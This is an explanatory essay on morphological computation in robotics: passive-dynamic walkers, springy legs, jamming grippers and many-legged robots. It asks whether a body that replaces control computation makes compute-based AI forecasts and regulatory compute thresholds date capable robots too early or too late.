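# Can a robot's body replace computation, and do compute-based AI forecasts mislead as a result?

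## What it would mean for a body to replace computation

A legged robot has to swing its legs and stay upright. In most robots, a computer handles both by calculating many times a second what each motor should do next. The body can do part of this work instead. Legs of the right length and weight swing forward on their own, and soft fingers bend to fit an object that no camera has measured. Roboticists have studied such effects in earnest since 1990, when McGeer's *Passive Dynamic Walking* described two-legged machines that walk down a shallow slope without any control system. Some forecasts of AI progress, and some laws, measure an AI system by the computation used to train it. This measure may be misleading for a robot whose skill comes partly from its body.

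### Two walking machines

*A Three-Dimensional Passive-Dynamic Walking Robot with Two Legs and Knees* (Collins, Wisse and Ruina, 2001) describes a walker with knees, swinging arms and no motor. It stands 85 cm tall, weighs 4.8 kg and walks down a 3.1-degree slope at about half a metre per second. Gravity supplies all 1.3 watts of its power. Honda's P3, a humanoid of the same period, weighed 130 kg and drew about 2 kilowatts while walking. Its computers drove the joints along planned paths, the mainstream method at the time. Unlike a passive walker, which never controls any of its joint angles, robots of that kind control all of them all the time (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2005).

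Per kilogram, the P3 drew more than fifty times as much power as the motorless walker. The saving in computation is much harder to measure. Subtracting the walker's computing load of zero from the P3's would not show how much computation good legs replace, because the two machines do different jobs. The walker needs its slope and stops on level ground. Pfeifer, Iida and Gómez, who were among the idea's chief advocates, conceded in *Morphological computation for adaptive behavior and cognition* (2006) that it had so far "defied serious quantification efforts". As a crude first step, they proposed comparing the computation used to move a leg forward under control with that used when a leg simply swings.

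### The terms

Any such comparison needs a unit. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one arithmetical step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on the kind of numbers computers use for measurements. FLOP per second measures how fast a chip works, and FLOP alone measures the total work a job took. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP if it runs for a week at its rated 312 trillion operations per second.

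Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. A robot's run-time compute is the number of operations per second that its controller performs while the robot acts. The controller is whatever turns sensor readings and goals into motor commands. It may be a simple circuit, a hand-written program, or a neural network. Roboticists also call it a policy if it learned its behaviour.

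Control is closed loop if it uses sensor readings and open loop if it ignores them. Pfeifer and colleagues describe a small four-legged robot with springy legs that runs under open-loop control. Each motor swings back and forth in a fixed rhythm, and the robot keeps a steady gait even though its controller has no information about where the feet are. Much of this steadiness comes from the robot's morphology, meaning its shape, mass distribution, materials, joints, and the placement of its sensors and motors.

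### Why training compute predicts what language models can do

Forecasters took up training compute because it has predicted the ability of language models rather well. It does so because it combines the size of a model with the amount of its training data, and more of either improves prediction. A model has N parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and is trained on D tokens, or word fragments. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted about two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to correct the parameters afterwards, so training compute C is roughly 6 × N × D. They found that the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, was proportional to C raised to the power −0.05, provided that developers split the compute sensibly between size and data. Ten times the compute therefore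 cut the loss by about 11 percent. Regularities of this kind are called scaling laws, and some of those they found held over more than seven orders of magnitude. The network's depth relative to its width hardly mattered.

Compute has also predicted ability, as distinct from loss, fairly well. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fitted curves to the test scores of smaller models to predict the scores of models with up to 6.7 times the training compute. Their predictions were off by about two percentage points on average across twelve tests. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance differences at the frontier to compute. Across all 809 models in their data, though, compute explained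 only about a third of the variation, and much of the rest came from developers' own techniques and the peculiarities of individual models. The relation between compute and ability can also change over time. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that the best score attainable with a given amount of compute stayed nearly constant on four of six tests but kept rising in mathematics.

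A compute-based forecast predicts when an AI ability will arrive by estimating how much compute the ability needs and when developers will have that much. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which started from estimates of how much computation a human brain does and gave a median date of 2052 for AI with an impact like that of the industrial revolution. Central estimates from compute-based models of general AI now fall in the 2030s, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law applies different rules to a model. For example, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

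### Three claims under one name

What the walker's legs do is usually called morphological computation. Rolf Pfeifer and Josh Bongard defined it in their 2007 book *How the Body Shapes the Way We Think* as processes that the body performs and that the brain would otherwise have to perform. Müller and Hoffmann noted in *What Is Morphological Computation?* that this can mean either that a good body reduces the total computation a task requires, or that the total stays the same and the body does some of it. Ghazi-Zahedi, Haeufle and colleagues (2015) added in *Evaluating Morphological Computation in Muscle and DC-motor Driven Models of Human Hopping* that the body's contribution varies with its behaviour and state, so nobody can assign a fixed contribution to a given body.

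A different division is more helpful for judging forecasts. The definition can cover a claim about run-time compute, a claim about training compute, and a claim that no computation happens at all. People often conflate these claims, but evidence for one may not support another.

The run-time claim is that a good body lets the controller do less while the robot acts. Two of the robots that Collins and colleagues presented in 2005 support it. Both add small motors to the passive design so that it can walk on level ground, and both use very little control. Their only sensors detect contact with the ground, and their only motor commands are on/off signals, one set per step. Comparable humanoids of that period needed substantial computation in real time. This is good evidence for the claim in steady walking on a flat floor, but it is little evidence for climbing stairs or carrying something up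 them.

The training claim is that a good body makes the controller easier to learn. A third robot from the same group, built at MIT, learned to walk with a policy of only 35 parameters. It made small random changes to them at each step and kept track of what helped. It typically had a working gait after about 600 steps, or ten minutes, with no simulation beforehand. Earlier attempts at learning to walk had needed either a prohibitive number of simulated trials or ready-made movements to start from. Collins and colleagues credit the natural stability of the passive design, which is plausible. But the earlier attempts also used different learning methods, so the faster learning can't be credited to the body alone.

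Another claim is that the result comes about without any computation. The standard example is the motorless walker. *Quantifying Morphological Computation based on an Information Decomposition of the Sensorimotor Loop* (2015) says that in this case there is "simply no computation available". In *The body is not there to compute*, Hoffmann (2025) repeats with approval a colleague's suggestion that the proper term would be "morphological non-computation". Researchers disagree about whether any bodies compute, but a forecaster can mostly set that dispute aside. Müller and Hoffmann point out that even if a better body simplifies the controller by a measurable amount, it doesn't follow that the body has taken over any computing.

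Only the training claim bears directly on forecasts and thresholds that count training compute. The formula above shows why. It comes from language models, but it works roughly for any simple network that uses all its parameters on every example. Two robots whose policies have a million parameters each both need about two million operations per decision, so their run-time compute is equal if they make the same number of decisions per second. If one of them has a naturally stable body and learns from a thousandth as many trials, its training compute is a thousandth of the other's, but their run-time compute is still equal. Robots can also differ in run-time compute and have the same training compute. A humanoid with a hand-written controller may compute heavily at every instant, but its training compute is zero, the same as a motorless walker's, so the two machines are equal on the measure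 that the laws use.

A body that reduces run-time computation could still affect a forecast indirectly. If the body simplifies the controller's job, a smaller network may be enough, and a smaller network takes less computation to train on each example. Where a forecaster starts from the computation in a brain, as Cotra did, a robot with a good body may need less than the brain figure suggests. In both cases, the forecast changes only if the estimate of training compute falls, and somebody has to show that it does.

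### Too late or too early

A compute-based forecast can date capable robots too late or too early. It may date them too late because the body supplies competence that the forecaster expected to come from training. Suppose that the compute available for a training run multiplies by g every year, and that a good body divides the compute a robot needs by k. The robot then becomes feasible log k / log g years before the forecast date. Heim and Koessler put the growth since about 2010 at a factor of four per year. At that pace, a tenfold saving brings the robot forward by less than two years, and a thousandfold saving by five. At the older pace of one doubling every two years, the thousandfold saving would bring it forward by twenty years. So even a very large contribution from the body causes only a modest error in the date while compute is growing fast, but a serious one if growth slows.

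All of this assumes that robots are limited by compute. If they are limited by data or hardware instead, the forecast errs the other way and predicts capable robots too early. In their work on scaling laws, Kaplan and colleagues found that returns diminish when model size grows and the dataset does not. By their estimate, a model eight times larger needs about five times the data to avoid a penalty. With a fixed dataset, extra compute cannot reduce the loss below a certain floor. Language models could draw on the world's written text, but robots need records of what happens when a machine pushes, lifts or drops things, and somebody has to produce these.

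The gecko is a good example of the importance of hardware. It climbs smooth walls thanks to the fine structure of its feet, and Müller and Hoffmann remark that without such feet it would fall off however large its brain. Leaving bodies out of a forecast therefore makes it too early for robots whose bodies nobody can build yet, as well as too late for robots with good bodies.

Compute thresholds have corresponding faults. A capable robot may fall below the threshold because its training took little compute, while a large robot model may exceed it yet be able to do little with the hands it has. Heim and Koessler accept more generally that some models with little compute could pose significant risks and some with a lot may pose hardly any, so they want thresholds to serve only as a first filter.

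Capable robots trained with very little compute would be some evidence that forecasts run late, but not enough, because better methods alone can reduce the compute a skill requires. Language models have no bodies, yet Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach one fixed, modest test score fell about fiftyfold among major developers in roughly two years. To attribute the savings to the body, one would want to compare two different bodies on the same task with the same learning method, and find that the worse body needs more training to reach the same level. The task would also have to be one that people want forecasts about, which walking down a ramp is not.

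If compute-based forecasts run early, robots would remain clumsy for years after the compute that a forecaster thought sufficient had become available. Adding compute would barely improve their performance, while adding data from real robots or fitting better hands would raise it. A low figure for training compute isn't enough to show whether forecasts run early or late, because the body may have made more training unnecessary, or the developers may have run out of data worth training on. Telling these apart requires looking at what the robot can do, and at how its performance changes when researchers change its body, data and compute one at a time.

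## Machines that walk without a controller

A passive-dynamic walker has no computer and no training data, so whatever it can do must come from its body and the slope under it. It is therefore the simplest case for studying how a body can do a controller's work, and how soon the body alone is no longer enough.

### One step down a slope

*Formation Mechanism of a Basin of Attraction for Passive Dynamic Walking* (Obayashi, Aoi and colleagues, 2014) gives the equations for a walker with two straight legs, a frictionless hinge at the hip, and nearly all its mass at the hip, with a little in the feet. The leg on the ground, or stance leg, is an inverted pendulum. Its angle θ, measured from a line perpendicular to the slope, obeys θ̈ = sin(θ − γ), where γ is the angle of the slope and time is in units of √(l/g), about a third of a second for a one-metre leg. Because the sine has a plus sign, instead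 of the minus sign that brings an ordinary pendulum back to the middle, the leg tips forward faster and faster once it has passed the vertical. The other leg swings forward from the hip as an ordinary pendulum and, if its length and mass distribution are right, arrives in front in time to stop the fall.

The machine loses energy each time its front foot lands. Until then, the hip moves in an arc around the back foot, and afterwards it moves in an arc around the front one. The impact removes the part of the hip's velocity that points along the new stance leg. The hip keeps a fraction cos φ of its speed, where φ is the angle between the legs. At 0.6 radians (34 degrees), which is typical of human walking, the machine loses 17 percent of its speed and 32 percent of its kinetic energy. It gains energy by walking downhill, since the hip ends each step a little lower than it began. The walk is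 steady when the energy gained in each step equals the energy lost at landing.

Rounded feet reduce the loss. McGeer calculated that if the radius of the feet equalled the length of the legs, the two legs would imitate a wheel and could in principle walk on level ground without using energy. Real machines fall well short of that. A straight leg also can't swing past another of the same length without scuffing the ground. McGeer's test machine, the founding example of passive walking, lifted its feet with tiny motors that did not propel it. These motors wasted about 3 joules per step, while the walking itself used only 0.2. He also calculated that a leg with a knee could bend and straighten at the right moments without a motor, and later walkers have relied on this.

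### Why an error shrinks

McGeer analysed the walk by describing the machine at the start of each step. Its state s at that moment consists of three numbers, the angle of the legs and the speed of each leg. The laws of mechanics determine the state at the start of the next step, which gives a step-to-step map, sₙ₊₁ = F(sₙ). A steady gait is a fixed point of the map, a state s* that leads back to itself after one step.

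The gait is useful in practice only if small errors die out. Close to the fixed point the map is nearly linear, so an error dₙ = sₙ − s* becomes dₙ₊₁ ≈ J dₙ, where J is the matrix of F's derivatives at s*. In certain directions, J multiplies an error by a fixed number, called an eigenvalue, at every step. If all the eigenvalues are smaller than one in magnitude, small errors die out over repeated steps and the gait is stable.

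McGeer's introductory example is a wagon wheel without its rim, which rolls downhill from spoke to spoke. One number describes it, the kinetic energy E just after a spoke lands. Suppose the slope adds 1 joule per step and each landing leaves 68 percent of the energy, as it does if the spokes are 0.6 radians apart and all the mass is at the hub. Then Eₙ₊₁ = 0.68 × (Eₙ + 1). The fixed point is 2.125 joules, because adding 1 gives 3.125, and 68 percent of that is 2.125. If the wheel starts with 1 joule too much, the excess falls to 0.68 joules after one step, 0.46 after two and about 0.1 after six. The excess shrinks without anything measuring or correcting it, because a wheel that rolls too fast loses more energy at each impact while the slope supplies the same amount. A wheel that rolls too slowly loses less energy at each impact and speeds up, unless it is so slow that the hub can't get over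 the next spoke, in which case it falls back.

For his test machine on a 2.5 percent slope, McGeer calculated multipliers of 0.70, −0.05 and −0.83. The 0.70 applies to errors in overall speed, as in the wheel. The −0.05 applies to errors in the swing of the free leg, which the next landing almost eliminates. The −0.83 applies to a mismatch between step length and speed. It is negative because the machine overshoots, alternating between steps that are too long and too short. This error takes about twelve steps to shrink to a tenth of its size. Passive walkers are generally stable, but only weakly. *Low-bandwidth reflex-based control for lower power walking* (Bhounsule, Cortell and colleagues, 2013) reports that their largest multiplier is rarely below about 0.6.

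### What walking costs

Engineers compare machines of different sizes by their cost of transport, which is the energy used divided by weight times distance travelled. A passive walker's cost of transport depends only on the slope. When a machine of weight W travels a distance d down a slope of angle γ, it descends d sin γ, so gravity supplies W d sin γ. At a steady speed the machine dissipates all of this energy, and dividing by W d gives a cost of transport of sin γ.

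McGeer's machine therefore had a cost of transport of about 0.025. He said this would be terrible for a car but was very good compared with bulldozers and many-legged crawlers. The walker that Collins and colleagues built in 2001 needed a slope of 3.1 degrees, which gives a cost of transport of 0.054. Dividing the 1.3 watts it used by its weight and speed gives the same number.

That walker was the first with two legs, knees and human-like motion in three dimensions. McGeer's had four legs in two pairs, like a person on crutches, so it couldn't fall sideways. Collins and colleagues removed this support and had to replace it with other mechanisms. Curved rails under each foot guided the body's lean from side to side. Each arm was fixed to the opposite leg to counter the twist that a swinging leg produces. Without arms, the machine reached the end of its five-metre ramp only twice. The builders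 noticed that people's arms move inwards as they swing forward, but when they copied this, the walker fell over immediately. They reversed the motion and it walked, though they did not know in detail why.

The builders found all this by tinkering. They did not simulate the machine in three dimensions because they could not model the collisions and the scrubbing of the feet well enough. A count of computing operations does not include the work of this search, which was only partly successful. When a practised person launched the walker, about 80 percent of launches led to steady walking, but the walker covered the whole ramp without straying off the side in only about 15 percent.

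### Motors in place of the slope

The three robots of 2005 used small motors or muscles for power instead of gravity. *Supporting Online Material for Efficient bipedal robots based on passive-dynamic walkers* (Collins, Ruina and colleagues, 2005) lists the robots' parts and programs.

Cornell's robot pushes off with its ankles. A small motor stretches a spring between steps, and the spring releases when switches under the other foot detect that the foot is about to land. The hip and knees swing freely, except that latches keep a leg straight while it bears weight. The robot's 68-line program waits for a switch to close, turns something on or off, and waits for the next switch. The processor receives about 20 bits per step, of which about seven concern the moment of foot contact.

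The Delft robot has passive ankles and instead powers its hip with artificial muscles that run on compressed carbon dioxide. Its ankle joints work like skateboard axles, so if the robot leans to one side, its feet steer it that way and it recovers much as a bicycle does. Its control program has about 30 lines. The program switches the muscles at each footfall and closes the knee latch 400 milliseconds later.

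MIT's robot carries much more equipment: tilt sensors, gyroscopes, a sensor at every joint, and a 700 MHz Pentium computer that runs the control program 200 times per second. Its body is simpler than the other robots' because the builders left out the knees to give the learning program fewer states. They also checked that the robot could walk down a ramp with its ankles locked. Learning could therefore start from a policy that did nothing, since the robot could already walk downhill and only ran out of energy on flat ground.

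The researchers wanted the robot to reproduce the ramp gait on level ground. After each step, the program compared the result with a running estimate of how well the robot should be doing, and used the difference to judge its latest random change to the policy, a method called actor-critic learning. Without the estimate, learning was extremely slow. When the researchers erased the policy but kept the estimate, the robot learned to walk again in about two minutes. The learned policy was more stable than any they could design by hand.

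The learning took very little compute. If the Pentium performed one operation per clock cycle, it did about 4 × 10¹¹ operations in the ten minutes that learning usually took. An A100 chip at its rated speed would do that many in just over a millisecond. But the robot was learning to sustain a gait that its body could almost produce on its own.

### The long walk of Ranger

The Cornell group's next well-known machine was Ranger, a 9.9-kilogram robot without knees, whose four legs move in two pairs like those of McGeer's machine. On 1 and 2 May 2011 it walked 65.2 kilometres around an indoor track on one battery charge, taking 186,076 steps in 30 hours and 49 minutes. Somebody steered it by radio, but nobody touched it. Its cost of transport was 0.28, which the group lowered to 0.19 in a later trial.

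Ranger relies on feedback control rather than passive stability, even though it looks like a triumph for passive walking. Its designers first searched in simulation for an energy-efficient pattern of motor currents. *Design and control of Ranger* (Bhounsule, Cortell and Ruina, 2012) describes how they reduced this pattern from 126 parameters to 15, then added a feedback controller that brought the total to 30. Without feedback, the robot always fell within a few steps. The controller checks the robot's motion when the stance leg is upright. If the robot is too slow, it pushes off harder, and if it is too fast, it takes a longer step, which loses more energy on landing. This follows McGeer's step-to-step view of walking, but a computer makes the corrections.

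### Where passive walking fails

Each passive walker works only on a narrow range of slopes. In the simple two-legged model, a regular gait is stable only on slopes below 0.015 radians, or about 0.9 degrees. As the slope increases further, the walker limps, repeating its motion every two steps, then every four, and then never exactly. Above 0.019 radians, about 1.1 degrees, Obayashi and colleagues find no stable walking at all. Walkers with different bodies suit different slopes, such as 3.1 degrees for the 2001 walker, but each still has a small range. A passive walker's build and the slope also determine its speed.

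A passive walker also needs a good start. According to McGeer, many tolerate an error of only a few percent in the initial speed of the stance leg, although a person can learn to launch them with little practice. Obayashi and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to the walker's inverted-pendulum motion, in which small differences grow exponentially near the upright position. As a result, only a narrow range of starting states leads to another step, and an even narrower range leads to lasting walking.

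McGeer calculated that a typical machine can withstand about a quarter of the shove that would topple it if it stood still with its legs locked. Small multipliers don't guarantee more resistance, since some machines that recover slowly from small errors withstand harder shoves than machines that recover fast. He thought a designer might sensibly accept a slightly unstable gait, with weak active control, in exchange for that resistance. A little friction in the hip can also make the gait impossible, and moving the legs' centre of mass by a few millimetres noticeably changes how the machine handles.

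Motors did not remove these weaknesses. When best tuned, Cornell's 2005 robot walked in about 30 percent of attempts, and on average one part broke per day of testing. An experienced person could launch the Delft robot successfully most of the time. In *Robots toddle along with human efficiency* (Ebert, 2005), Ruina, who co-designed the Cornell machines, said that the Cornell and Delft robots could only go forwards. The MIT robot, which had gyroscopes and a Pentium processor, could start, stop, steer and walk backwards, within a small range of speeds. Even Ranger's record-setting controller could handle only slopes of about one degree and bumps of a few millimetres, and the more energy-efficient version needed a flat linoleum floor.

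By 2013 the Cornell group had largely given up on passive stability, though it had built the best machines that relied on it. Bhounsule and colleagues, Ruina among them, called these machines fussy and saw little evidence that passive strategies could come near the reliability practical robots need. They suggested that the early successes had "mis-inspired" some researchers, themselves included.

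### Energy is not computation

People often cite these robots as proof that a good body saves both energy and computation, two claims that the measurements support to very different degrees. In the table, the mechanical cost of transport counts only the work that motors, muscles or gravity put into the walk, while the total cost of transport also includes losses in the motors and power for the electronics. The figures for Ranger come from Bhounsule and colleagues, and those for the other robots come from Collins and colleagues.

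| Walker | Control | Mechanical cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 passive walker | none | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Cornell biped | 68 lines of code, on/off signals | 0.055 | 0.2 |
| Delft biped | about 30 lines of code, on/off signals | 0.08 | 5.3 |
| MIT biped | learned policy, 200 updates per second | at least 0.02 | 10.5 |
| Ranger, most economical version | about 10,000 lines of code, 500 updates per second | 0.04 | 0.19 |
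| Honda's Asimo | continuous control of every joint | 1.6 | 3.2 |
| Human | nervous system | 0.05 | 0.3, or 0.2 without resting metabolism |

Every machine based on a passive walker uses close to as much mechanical energy as a human, relative to weight and distance, while Asimo uses far more. Total energy use doesn't follow this pattern. MIT's robot used about three times as much total energy as Asimo for its weight and distance, largely because it was a light, slow machine with a powerful computer on board. The Delft robot's total is high because most of the energy in its compressed gas is wasted when the pressure drops, which has nothing to do with walking or control.

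Simplifying a robot's controller can increase its energy use. In theory, pushing off just before the other foot lands takes about a quarter of the energy of pushing off just after. The Cornell designers first tried the earlier push, but their primitive controller could not time it precisely enough, so they accepted the higher energy use to keep the controller simple. Ranger's designers instead accepted more complex control to save energy. *How one might realize practical, energy-efficient legged robots* (Bhounsule, Cortell and Ruina, 2012) lists six on-board computers and around 30 sensors on the robot. In its most energy-efficient trial, the electronics took 45 percent of the power and the mechanical work of walking only 21 percent. The robot's cost of transport had fallen about eightfold since 2006, and the designers thought that up to a factor of four might have come from fixing electronic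 faults that their simulations had helped them find.

The comparison with Asimo is even weaker evidence. Collins and colleagues estimated its energy use from published figures for its weight, speed and battery life. Asimo could also climb stairs and kick a ball. Bhounsule and colleagues could not say whether such robots use so much energy because of their control method, their heavily geared motors, or a lack of attention to saving power.

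The evidence that a robot's body can replace computation still covers only steady walking on a flat floor. A short program can compute a great deal, but the Cornell and Delft programs do almost no arithmetic, so the body greatly reduces the computation needed for this one task. The reduction shrank as soon as the designers wanted reliability, steering or a choice of speeds.

Robot designers still use passive dynamics to save energy, but not to reduce computation. *The Duke Humanoid* (2024) describes a learning method that rewards a robot for exploiting passive dynamics to save energy. Choi, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion*, trained a controller for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 powered joints, in a simulation where gravity was at first tilted forward by up to five degrees, as if the floor sloped downhill.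 They then removed the tilt and finished the training under normal gravity. In simulation, the mechanical cost of transport fell by 6.8 to 15.2 percent, depending on speed. On the real robot, it fell by 16.3 percent when training also rewarded resemblance to recorded human walking. Without that reward, it fell by 4.5 percent, which was within the variation between trials. The robot's body and the controller's inputs and outputs stayed the same throughout, so the method saved energy but not run-time compute. The robots trained with the tilt also learned to step sooner, but this was due to the change in training.

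## Soft and springy bodies that simplify walking and grasping

Passive walkers need a smooth floor and a careful launch. Other machines use springy legs, soft surfaces or more legs than they need to handle rough ground or unfamiliar objects with little or no sensing. Nearly all of them run on hand-designed commands, so they provide evidence about run-time compute but little about training compute.

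### Springs that act before reflexes can

An animal that steps into a hole can't correct its stride at once, because a signal has to travel from the leg to the spinal cord or brain and back before the muscle can respond. Reynaga and Azizi (2026), in *Mechanical control*, put such delays at 10 to 500 milliseconds, depending on which senses are involved. A body falling at one metre per second drops five centimetres in 50 milliseconds.

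A springy leg responds without this delay. Its force is roughly kx + cv, where x is how far the leg is compressed, v is how fast it is being compressed, and k and c measure its stiffness and damping. If the ground is lower than expected, the body falls further and lands faster. The leg then compresses faster and further than usual, which raises its force. The damping also removes some of the extra energy, so the next step starts closer to normal. McGeer's walkers recover from errors in a similar way, but they lose the energy when a stiff leg hits the ground.

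Biologists call this immediate mechanical response a preflex. Araz, Weidner and colleagues (2023), in *Muscle preflex response to perturbations in locomotion*, report that it begins within a few milliseconds, about ten times faster than a reflex. To isolate it, they simulated a person hopping on level ground, onto a 5 cm step and off one. They then took nine fibres from a rat's leg muscle and stretched them as the simulated landings would have. They held the fibres' activation constant, so no nervous system could adjust the response. The fibres' initial stiffness was the same in all three cases, but the force then varied with the size of the disturbance. The difference in energy absorbed came more from the leg's motion, which determined how far each fibre stretched, than from the fibres' damping. More strongly activated fibres were also stiffer, so an animal can prepare for a landing by adjusting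 how strongly it activates its muscles beforehand.

Experiments on living animals point the same way. When researchers push cockroaches sideways, the insects' force against the ground peaks far sooner than a reflex could produce it, according to *Effects of sensorimotor delays and muscle force capacity limits*. *Tuning of feedforward control enables stable muscle force-length dynamics* describes guinea fowl in which a calf muscle had lost the feedback from its own sensors. When the birds met an obstacle, the muscle adjusted its work much as an intact one does. But the birds had also begun to activate it 23 milliseconds earlier in each stride, and they had become worse at varying how long it stayed active. The muscle's mechanics produced much of the adjustment, but they depended on how the nervous system activated the muscle.

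Roboticists applied the idea around 2000. RHex has six springy legs, each turned by one motor at the hip, and the Sprawl robots have pistons for legs and rubbery hips. Both run over rough ground to a fixed rhythm without sensing the ground. The argument from speed is weaker for robots than for animals, because computers can respond faster than reflexes. Ranger's computers, for example, updated its commands every two milliseconds, which is faster than any reflex. But however fast the processor is, a motor still needs time to build up force and move a leg, so springs remain useful in robots, though they help less than they do in a guinea fowl.

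Springs also respond only in ways that a designer or evolution has set in advance. The simulated hopper that Araz and colleagues used became unstable on upward steps of more than 5 cm. In an example from Reynaga and Azizi, a mantis shrimp takes about 333 milliseconds to load the spring in its striking limb and about 33 to strike, and it can't correct the strike once it has begun. A springy leg can keep a robot running, but the robot needs some other form of control to choose a direction, stop at a cliff or place a foot on a particular stone.

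### A bag of coffee as a hand

Before a robot can grasp an object with fingers, it has to determine such things as how far to spread them and where to put them, which may require a model of the object's shape and stiffness. Brown, Rodenberg and colleagues (2010), in *Universal Robotic Gripper based on the Jamming of Granular Material*, replaced the fingers with a rubber bag of ground coffee, 4.3 cm in radius. A robot arm presses the bag onto an object, and the loose grains flow around it. A pump then removes air from the bag, which shrinks the volume of the grains by less than half a percent. This is enough to wedge them against one another, and the bag hardens in the shape it has taken. Physicists call this change jamming. Letting the air back in makes the bag soft again.

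The bag holds an object in up to three ways, one of which is friction. As the bag shrinks, it pinches the object along a narrow ring. On a sphere gripped from above, let θ be the angle from the top of the sphere down to this ring, and μ the coefficient of friction. A pinching force F then holds the sphere with a force of F × (μ sin θ − cos θ). The cos θ term is subtracted because part of the squeeze pushes the sphere out of the bag. For rubber, μ is about 1, so the holding force is zero at 45 degrees, a little over a third of F at 60 degrees, and equal to F at 90 degrees, where the ring lies on the sphere's equator.

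Suction strengthens the grip on smooth objects because the ring forms an airtight seal against them. When the object starts to pull away, the gap beneath the bag widens and the pressure in it drops. The bag held smooth spheres about ten times as firmly as porous or powdered ones. It can also lock around an object if it reaches past the object's widest point or around a protrusion, because the hardened grains must bend before the object can escape.

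Brown and colleagues tried each object ten times. The gripper picked up small light bulbs, sweets, bottle caps, foam earplugs and many pieces of hardware every time, and it could also lift raw eggs. It failed with thin disks lying flat and hemispheres larger than about half its own size, because the bag couldn't reach far enough down their sides. It also failed with a cotton ball, which was too soft to pinch. These failures are mechanical, so better software would not fix them.

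The gripper saves computation only while gripping, when the controller just has to switch a pump on and off. Something else must find the object, decide that it is the right one, and bring the arm to it. Brown and colleagues described their subject as "gripping, not manipulation". An arm fitted with the bag could pour water from a glass and draw with a pen, but the arm supplied all the movement. The strength of the grip depends on the object's shape and surface, and the gripper has no sensor to measure it, so it can't apply an exact force, such as two newtons, on request. It does hold objects steadily, and in one test a sideways load equal to the object's weight moved the object by only 7 micrometres. Exact placement is harder, because an object may shift while the grains flow around it, and the robot would need a camera or another sensor to detect the shift.

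Soft fingers extend the same principle. *Embodying Physical Computing into Soft Robots* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) mentions tentacles that curl around objects of widely different shapes when all are inflated to the same pressure. Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin went further and used a fixed sequence of commands to turn a cube in an air-powered soft hand, without sensing the cube. The fingers give way where the cube pushes against them, so small errors in its position matter less. But the sequence continues even if the cube falls out, and turning the cube to a different face requires a different sequence.

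### Extra legs in place of sensing

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed in 1948 that a message can cross a noisy wire reliably if the sender adds the right kind of redundancy. *Multi-legged matter transport* (Chong, He and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to walking. It treats each planned contact between a foot and the ground as a bit of the message, and uneven ground as noise that delays, shortens or deletes contacts. The paper's robots look like centipedes and move slowly enough that friction stops them whenever they stop pushing.

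Suppose each pair of legs has probability b of missing the ground on any step. The remaining pairs carry the weight and keep pushing, so the robot loses all its thrust only if all N pairs miss. If the misses are independent, this happens with probability bᴺ. The robot's average speed is therefore about C × (1 − bᴺ), where C is the speed it approaches as legs are added. If b is one half, the average speed is 50 percent of C with one pair of legs, 88 percent with three, and 98 percent with six. Speed also varies less as legs are added.

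Taking more steps doesn't make up for having fewer legs. The robot's average speed settles over a long walk, but the errors in distance keep accumulating, so it will eventually arrive, at a time that can't be predicted.

To test the model, Chong and colleagues built courses from 10 cm blocks of random height and sent robots with 6 to 16 legs across them. All the robots repeated a programmed stepping pattern without any sensing. The six-legged robots eventually covered 60 cm, but their times varied widely, while the 16-legged robots were consistently quick. Adding legs beyond ten made little difference, as the model predicts. A 12-legged robot with a vertical wave added to its gait also crossed pebbles and rock piles. The wave made crossing times more consistent but slowed the robot on flat ground. *Robust control for multi-legged elongate robots in noisy environments* (2025) examines this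 trade-off between robustness and speed, which arises from adding legs as well as from changing the gait.

This is the clearest case so far of a body replacing sensing, because the researchers varied the number of legs and kept the control the same. The replacement is incomplete, though, since a little sensing and computation still made robots with redundant legs much faster. *Probabilistic approach to feedback control enhances multi-legged locomotion on rugged landscapes* (2024) reports that, with sensors that detect only whether a foot is touching the ground, such robots went 30 to 60 percent faster on rough outdoor terrain than under open-loop control. The controller did very little arithmetic. According to *Learning to enhance multi-legged robot on rugged landscapes* (2024), it adjusted the height of the vertical wave based on how far the actual contacts departed from the ideal ones.

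Chong and colleagues accept that sensors help when a robot gets stuck or the terrain changes. Their model also covers only one task, travelling a set distance in a set time. *Frame-Coded Legged Locomotion over Noisy Terrain* (2026) points out that every pair of legs in that model pushes in the same way, which prevents a broader range of behaviour. It proposes a code in which the legs jointly carry several commands for the whole body, and proves that the robot can still move reliably, though someone or something must still issue the commands.

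### Robots that run on air

Some soft robots use no electronics. *Electronics-free pneumatic circuits for controlling soft-legged robots* (2021) presents a four-legged walking robot powered by a constant supply of compressed air. Its basic controller is a ring of three soft valves. Each valve passes air to the next when the pressure controlling it is low and, after a short delay, shuts the air off when that pressure is high. The ring can't settle into a steady state, because if the first valve passes air, the second shuts, so the third passes air, which shuts the first. A pulse of pressure therefore travels around the ring and inflates the legs in turn. With seven valves, arranged as two oscillators, the robot walked 270 percent faster.

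The robot could also respond to touch. Its builders explain in IEEE Spectrum's *Soft Legged Robot Uses Pneumatic Circuitry to Walk Like a Turtle* that a soft sensor on the front flips another valve, which makes the robot walk backwards. A person could also steer it with a tethered hand-held controller. Michael Tolley, who leads the group, said that a pneumatic computer was possible in principle, but that these components were better suited to responding directly to the environment. According to UC San Diego, where the group works, coping with a variety of obstacles would take more sensors and a more complex air circuit. The group planned to try using ordinary electronics for higher functions.

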